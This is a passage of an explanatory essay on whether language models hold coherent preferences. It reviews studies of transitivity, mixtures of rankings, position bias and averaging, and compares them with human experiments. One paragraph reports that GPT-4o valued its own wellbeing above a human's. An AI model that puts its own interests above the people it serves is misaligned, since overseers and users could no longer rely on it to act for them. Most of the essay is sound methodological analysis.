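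Buchanan and Foster call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, though they don't mean Arrow's condition on collective rankings. They link it to position effects, since models with a strong bias towards one letter, such as Gemma 4, tended to be the most sensitive to the added option. The failure isn't a sign that a model has pooled many investors' views, because if every investor ignored the inferior portfolio, adding it wouldn't change the proportion of investors choosing each of the other two.

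### Coherence from calculation

Portfolios are a favourable case because two numbers describe each option completely. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used more varied questions to test completeness, transitivity and two further conditions of expected utility theory. Models complied more when they reasoned before answering, and without reasoning they often failed even basic requirements. They appeared much less coherent than in Buchanan and Foster's study, which found near-perfect transitivity from one-letter answers. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap.

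When reasoning models had no other instructions, they generally chose the gamble with the highest expected winnings. Calculating expected winnings correctly is enough to make such choices coherent, so they are evidence that the model can calculate, but they reveal little about what it or anybody else values. The preferences were also easy to replace. When a prompt told Qwen3 4B to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, although its compliance with the conditions fell only modestly. A single model can therefore have several fairly coherent sets of preferences, depending on the prompt.

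### When the order is consistent but the amounts are not

Preferences can have a transitive order even when the amounts behind them are inconsistent. If someone says that A is worth $10 more than B, B is worth $10 more than C, and A is worth $5 more than C, the order A, B, C is consistent, but no set of values matches all three statements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for this inconsistency.

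Each prompt described what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Some prompts asked for the most that person would pay for one item. Others gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers. If U(x) is the value of item x in dollars and p is its price, an offer is worth U(x) − p, so the most the person would pay for each item determines the price change that would make them indifferent.

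Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $250 for a room listed at $200, and up to $400 for a room listed at $300. They would gain $50 from the first room and $100 from the second, so the second room's price could rise by $50 before they were indifferent between the two. If the model also estimates that the second room would have to be $20 cheaper for them to be indifferent, that estimate favors the first room, while the earlier ones favor the second.

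Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. The questions fell into nine groups. For each group, the researchers looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers, without restricting how an item's value depended on its features. For five models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups, even allowing for random variation. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

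These were estimates of another person's preferences, so they don't directly test the model's own. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues propose asking people the same questions. Still, both this audit and the portfolio experiment suggest that models' rankings are more reliable than the strength of their preferences. This is a bigger problem for exchange rates between lives, which depend on that strength, than for the finding that circular preferences are rare.

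### One mind or a crowd

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They present strong evidence against the alternative view that models merely repeat scattered biases from their training text. If a model had picked up each opinion separately, its choices would hardly fit one set of utilities, and those utilities would not predict its answers to open-ended questions.

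But a model could also have pooled the opinions of the people who wrote its training text into one ranking. Adding up utilities or Borda points always gives a ranking, and so does majority voting when opinions lie along a line. Even when opinions don't, majority cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) are so rare in real elections that a model that always sided with the majority of voters would also have a cycle rate well below 1%. The result does count against the model following the majorities of a crowd with random rankings, because those would form cycles far more often.

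Thurstone's formula itself can describe a crowd. Suppose each author has a fixed utility for every outcome, these utilities are normally distributed across authors, and an author's utility for one outcome is unrelated to their utility for another. If a randomly chosen author answers each question, the same formula gives the share who prefer x to y. The mean μ(x) is then the authors' average utility for x, and σ²(x) measures how much they disagree about it. A 69% preference for the carbon tax over the kayak could mean that one mind wavers or that 69% of authors want the tax. A good fit can't distinguish between them. (Real opinions are not independent in this way, so the formula would fit a real crowd less exactly.)

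The decisiveness of large models is also inconclusive evidence. Answers sampled faithfully from a divided crowd would often be indecisive, but low temperature and post-training both make the more common answer more likely. In the earlier example with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of a circle from about 10% to 1.4%, without changing whose opinions went into the answers. Lowering the temperature has this effect only because the majority preferences in that example already form a ranking.

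The lottery results have the same limitation. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a weighted sum of people's utilities follows the same rule for valuing gambles as one person's utilities do. A model could therefore value a gamble correctly either because it has one consistent set of values or because it has added up many people's values.

*Utility Engineering* also found that more capable models rank the outcomes more similarly, and tentatively attributes this to overlapping training text. Pooling would produce such convergence, since averages over large, overlapping crowds resemble each other. If each model had instead adopted a different author's values, there would be no reason to expect convergence. But the models are all assistants, so they could also have converged because developers wanted similar assistants. The convergence is also limited, as the nearly fourfold range in risk aversion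 shows.

### Preferences made to order

The same researchers also deliberately trained a model on pooled preferences, to bring its values closer to those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected by lot to deliberate on public questions. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and recorded how the six voted. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares. They sampled the profiles separately for each question, so the target was not the view of any one person or fixed group.

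On questions outside the training set, the retrained model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before retraining. In open questions, it chose the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. So preferences made from pooled votes guided its free choices almost as often as its earlier preferences had. Researchers who had tested only the retrained model could not have learned from this test where its preferences came from.

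Buchanan and Foster likewise trained Llama 3.1 8B to have specific levels of risk aversion. They set β to 0.0001 in one version, which is close to ignoring risk, and to 0.0045 in another, and each model's choices closely matched its target. The researchers set these preferences by picking a number, so a coherent preference can come from a formula as well as from a crowd or a developer's decision.

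Pooled human opinion can't easily explain every result in *Utility Engineering*, though. Some outcomes concern the model's own existence, and GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people have written about that choice from an AI's point of view. The preference might come from science fiction, from the character that post-training gave the assistant, or from the model taking "you" to mean a human reader.

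### Whether anyone holds these values

A consistent ranking might still be one that nobody holds. To find out, researchers could ask people to make the same choices and measure how closely anyone's answers match the model's. *Utility Engineering* compares models with American politicians, but Llama 3.3 70B generated the politicians' answers. Its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had utilities that correlated at 0.98, while its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. These correlations show how much Llama can vary its rankings on request, but they don't show what the politicians themselves would have chosen.

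*Do LLMs Have Values?* compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten basic values. The models formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The study attributes this to the way developers align their models. An average of all respondents would lie somewhere in the middle of the human range, so the result is evidence against both simple averaging and the idea that models reflect some nation's values.

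A model that is far from every national group in its values could still be close to an unusual person in one of them, because individuals differ far more than countries do. Requiring an exact match would be unreasonable, as it was for the 28 propositions in Los Angeles County. It would be fairer to test whether the model is further from its nearest human neighbour than people usually are from theirs.

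## Testing for one ranking, several rankings or an artefact of averaging

Asking a language model the same question a hundred times shows how often it gives each answer, which is more informative than knowing only which answer is more common. In 2026, two groups of researchers used such rates to test whether a model's choices come from one ranking or several, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

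### Two sets of choice rates

Suppose one model chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time and C over A two thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. But a model that used each of the three rankings in Condorcet's example a third of the time would produce these rates.

Another model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. Its more frequent choice in each pair fits the ranking A, B, C, yet no mixture of rankings can produce these rates. In such a mixture, 10% of the rankings would put B above A and 10% would put C above B. At least 80% would therefore put A above B and B above C, and so A above C. The model would then have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, rather than 55%.

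Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In a mixture of rankings, the three rates must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The first model's rates add up to exactly 2. The second model's add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25, which is too much.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate the first case with a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She seems to prefer the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her preferences are transitive on any given day. The psychologists note that with up to five options, some mixture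 of rankings fits the rates if and only if every trio satisfies the inequality. With more options, the rates have to meet further conditions.

The inequality can also distinguish a crowd from a person whose preferences are circular. If Nora always chose the mountains over the city, the city over the coast and the coast over the mountains, her three rates would add up to 3. But if she made each of these choices only 60% of the time, the rates would add up to 1.8, and her choices would look like a mixture of rankings.

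### Two meanings of "random utility"

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the second example, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time. The first example also fails this condition.

This condition should hold for a chooser with one utility for each option and the same amount of random error for all of them. The further apart two utilities are, the less often the error reverses the choice. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C.

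The two 2026 studies use the term "random utility model" differently. One uses it for a single list of utilities with independent errors drawn from the same distribution, and the other uses it for any mixture of rankings. A set of choices can easily fail the first kind of model and fit the second.

A chooser with a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity if it is less certain about some outcomes than others. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices allows for this by giving each outcome its own variance. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, an umbrella 0 and a carbon tax −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4, so the chooser is much less certain about the tax. The formula then predicts that the kayak beats the umbrella 92% of the time, the umbrella beats the tax 55% of the time and the kayak beats the tax 65% of the time. Strong stochastic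 transitivity would require that last figure to be at least 92%.

Those rates fit a mixture of rankings, because the three utilities put the options in some order each time they vary. One uncertain set of values can therefore fit a mixture well, so a good fit doesn't show that a model has several value systems.

### Several rankings in seven models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models contain several rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, American cities by population and radioactive isotopes by half-life. They also chose which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected such choices from the public.

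The researchers asked about every pair of items in both orders and with four wordings, several times each. They measured how far the choices in each trio fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they simulated data in which the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the difference between their overall win rates.

Even with the wording and order held fixed, every model fell short on every task by more than the simulations did. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. GPT-OSS 20B's choices among one trio were circular. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

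The test used by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ranking with equal, independent errors. But a single ranking with unequal errors can also violate the condition it tests, as with the carbon tax, so their conclusion that no single ranking can explain such results, however noisy the choices are, is too strong. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

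They then fitted a mixture directly. In their model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ)],

where the sum covers up to five components. Component k has weight πₖ and gives item i the score θᵢₖ. With probability αₖ it tosses a fair coin instead of using its scores, because language models sometimes say that they are choosing at random. Without the coin toss, each component is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model that developers use to fit reward models.

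How evenly the weight is spread among the components matters more than how many there are, so the researchers report an effective count, e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. Two equally weighted components give an effective count of 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. An asterisk marks the four counts for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
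|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Counts close to five need some caution, because five is the most the method can find. On artificial data with five components, the method also recovered the smaller ones less accurately.

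To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry–Luce ranking in most cases. It helped most with half-lives and the Moral Machine, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. They say one component was nearly enough for those last two tasks, but their component counts for them go up to 3.49 and 4.86. If extra components don't improve predictions, there is less reason to think the model has that many rankings.

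### What the components represent

The Moral Machine results also include human choices, which split into three components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. Choices in the largest component spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. Those in the second spare doctors, executives and law-abiding people at the expense of children and pregnant women.

Gemma 4 31B has only one component on this task. It correlates with the largest human component (a rank correlation of 0.68) but not with the third (about 0), so the model's ranking seems to reflect the views of the largest faction rather than an average of all three. Its smaller predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, has two components that match neither of the two main human ones. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06), although the same company developed both.

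The researchers inferred the human components from how often people overall chose each option, without tracking individuals across dilemmas, so a component may not be any person's ranking. The 59% is a share of choices, and one person's choices could come from more than one component.

The factual tasks raise more doubt about what the components mean. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks US cities by population, Denver, which is actually 19th, comes third in components with weights of 29% and 12% but 41st in the main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. On moral questions, however, they take multiple components as a sign of several coherent value systems, and they describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". The statistical pattern is the same in both cases, so if a model can have three incompatible rankings of cities by population, three rankings of people to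 save could also be partly confusion.

A mixture of rankings does not explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by about three percentage points more than expected on both the Moral Machine and half-lives, although the researchers found only one component for each. They also found only one component for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture must cause these inconsistencies, such as unequal errors or mistakes about particular pairs.

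Some components may also come from the prompts. The researchers held the wording and order fixed when they tested transitivity, but fitted the components to answers from all the wordings and both orders. Half the wordings gave the model a role to play, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If the model ranks jokes differently when it plays a comedian, the comedian's ranking could appear as a separate component of the mixture.

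The study also can't show whether a user would get answers from a single component throughout a conversation. The model answered each question separately, and separate answers can't distinguish an average author from a mixture of authors. Researchers would have to ask several questions in one conversation and check whether the answers tend to come from the same component.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

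In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less evidence of mixtures. They used seven moral principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each one-sentence story described a violation of one principle, and the model chose which of two violations was morally worse.

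The researchers used six groups of seven stories, arranged by how wrong people considered them. The most serious group included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the least serious included a woman refusing to stand when a judge enters the courtroom. Each group contained 21 pairs of stories. Five models with reasoning turned off compared every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

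Wasson and colleagues didn't estimate the rates from repeated answers. They read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the first word of its reply, before the program sampled either of them. They then applied three tests to each set:

- *One ranking* requires a single ranking whose choice has a probability of at least 50% in every pair.
- *One decisive ranking* raises this to at least 90%.
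- *A mixture of rankings* requires weights on the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles that together reproduce all 21 probabilities.

| Model | One ranking | One decisive ranking | A mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
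| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure in these choices as partial and unstable. Still, 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a model decided each of the 21 pairs by coin toss, its choices would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time.

The order of presentation is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the trios that violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story group. In one group, Grok first ranked a woman who deliberately runs over a squirrel as the worst offender. With the order reversed, it ranked a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman as the worst, the driver as the second least bad, and an employee who eats pizza off a dead body at a morgue as the least bad.

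A ranking of this kind may partly reflect the order in which the options are presented. Suppose a list always has the order A, B, C, and a model always picks whichever of two options comes first. Its choices form the transitive ranking A, B, C, whatever the options are, and reversing the list reverses the ranking.

### How pooling can create or reveal a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all six groups of stories and both orders. For every model except Llama 4, the averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. This included Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on every separate set. All four rankings put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier human study.

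Averaging can produce this result from choices with no such structure, as two invented sets of rates show.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Total around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

The first set is circular, the second is circular in the opposite direction, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. Their average fits the ranking A, B, C and even satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If every separate set fits a mixture of rankings, the average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. But averaging several sets that each fit a single ranking can produce a circular set, as in Condorcet's example.

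Wasson and colleagues call the pooled structure an illusion and say that the pooled rankings match none of the models' separate sets. Their detailed results support the second claim for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth group of stories, in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders may also reveal a ranking the model already had. Suppose that, order aside, a model's odds of choosing C over B and B over A are each about 7.4 to 1, but putting an option first multiplies its odds by about 66. If the list always runs A, B, C, the model chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 55% of the time. These are the rates given earlier, which no mixture of rankings can produce. With the list reversed, A almost never wins. On average, C beats B and B beats A 55% of the time each, and C beats A 72% of the time,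 which correctly reveals the ranking C, B, A.

Mazeika and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, used both orders for this reason. Averaging over the six groups of stories is harder to justify, because the stories differ. Someone can consistently think that trapping cats is worse than vandalising a courthouse, and that staying out past curfew is worse than a small unkindness, without having one ranking of care and authority that covers both judgements. People had also rated violations of physical care as worse than violations of loyalty in every group, so the pooled ranking may partly reflect how serious the chosen examples were. Averaging only the two orders within each group would show how much of the apparent structure comes from removing position bias.

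### Why the two studies disagree

The conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Every component in the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted is itself a mixture of rankings in Wasson and colleagues' broader sense. The random errors in a Bradley–Terry–Luce model can reorder the options each time, and deciding every pair by coin toss gives the same choice rates as picking a ranking completely at random. Choices that followed the fitted model exactly would therefore pass the mixture test.

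But Chawla and colleagues asked whether several components predict choices better than one, which they can do without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities. They read these probabilities directly from the model, so sampling error cannot explain even a small mismatch. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. It follows one ranking decisively, but its probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.03. No mixture of rankings can exceed 2, so the model fails the mixture test. One of Llama 4's sets passed the decisive test, but none fitted a mixture.

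This also makes it misleading to compare the 36 sets that fit one ranking with the 13 that fit a mixture. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single ranking usually explains transitive choices better than a mixture does. However, their test for a single ranking uses only which option is more likely to be chosen, whereas the mixture test uses the exact probabilities. A single ranking that had to predict exact probabilities, for example through Thurstone's formula, would also have to pass the mixture test. The 47 sets that failed the mixture test are therefore evidence against one noisy utility function as much as against several rankings.

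The two studies also collected answers differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete replies, and some of their models reasoned before answering. They combined the replies across wordings and orders before fitting the mixture, which makes the fit easier, as the pooled results from Wasson and colleagues show. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate, so any preference for the first or second position remained in the data. Their models had to answer immediately, and they leave open whether deliberation would add transitive structure.

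The two studies also have hardly any models in common. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model in the other study, is much larger than any model Chawla and colleagues tested. Running both analyses on the same answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

### Whether people pass the same tests

The claim that averaging destroys coherence assumes that individual people are coherent to begin with. The classic evidence against that assumption comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky offered Harvard students choices among five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a 1/24 higher probability of winning, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The students saw each probability only as the black part of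 a disc, which made small differences hard to judge.

Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the discs showing the odds looked nearly the same, and the one with better odds when the discs were clearly different. Someone who follows this rule has circular preferences, choosing each gamble over the next and the last over the first. He invited 18 students to a first session and selected the eight who showed signs of using the rule. Over five weeks, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

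Six of the eight had circular majority preferences, all in the expected direction. The first student chose each gamble over the next between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, students compared college applicants by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 students who showed a similar pattern, and 31% of their trios were circular, compared with about 20% expected if their preferences were transitive but varied randomly. None of the 15 realised that their preferences were circular, and a few emphatically denied that this was possible.

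Nora's circular holiday preferences came from counting how many criteria each option won, while Tversky's students switched from one criterion to another. Tversky chose the participants and options to produce circular preferences, so his results show that such preferences can occur, but not how common they are.

Tversky's results may not show that the students had circular preferences. He called one option preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, but Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a person who uses different rankings at different moments can have circular majorities without ever having a circular preference. Tversky's statistical test was also unsuitable for hypotheses about whether rates lie above or below one half. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a suitable test, only one student's circular majorities remained statistically significant.

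The first student chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60% of the time and the fifth over the first 85% of the time. These rates add up to 2.15, more than a mixture allows. But with only 20 choices per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance.

Researchers still disagree about whether such circles are real. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent replications of Tversky's experiment did not find the same pattern, and notes that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his original data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals with circular majorities in the direction their model predicted. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because circular majorities can come from either a mixture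 of transitive preferences or preferences that are truly circular.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled from groups of people. Only 12 fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, and four did so significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence for coherent individuals than it may seem, because pooling can make choices fit a mixture even if some people's preferences are circular, as it did with Gemini's answers. If one person always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and another always prefers the reverse, their combined rates are all 50%, which fits a mixture perfectly.

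Studies of individuals have a related problem. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws a new preference at random for each choice. But a person may keep the same ranking for an afternoon and have a different one the following week. Researchers could detect this by looking at which answers came together, but not from the choice rates alone. They could use the same information to find out whether a language model keeps to one ranking within a conversation.

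Wasson and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Regenwetter as evidence that people's moral judgements are transitive. That study is the closest human comparison, because they adapted their own test from it. But researchers can estimate people's choice rates only from repeated answers, so they allow for random variation when testing those rates. The test of the language models made no such allowance. Without it, the first of Tversky's students would also fail the mixture test, as would 12 of the 107 groups. The models' failure rate was still much higher, at 47 out of 60, although most of the human studies involved five or fewer options, which leaves fewer ways to fail.
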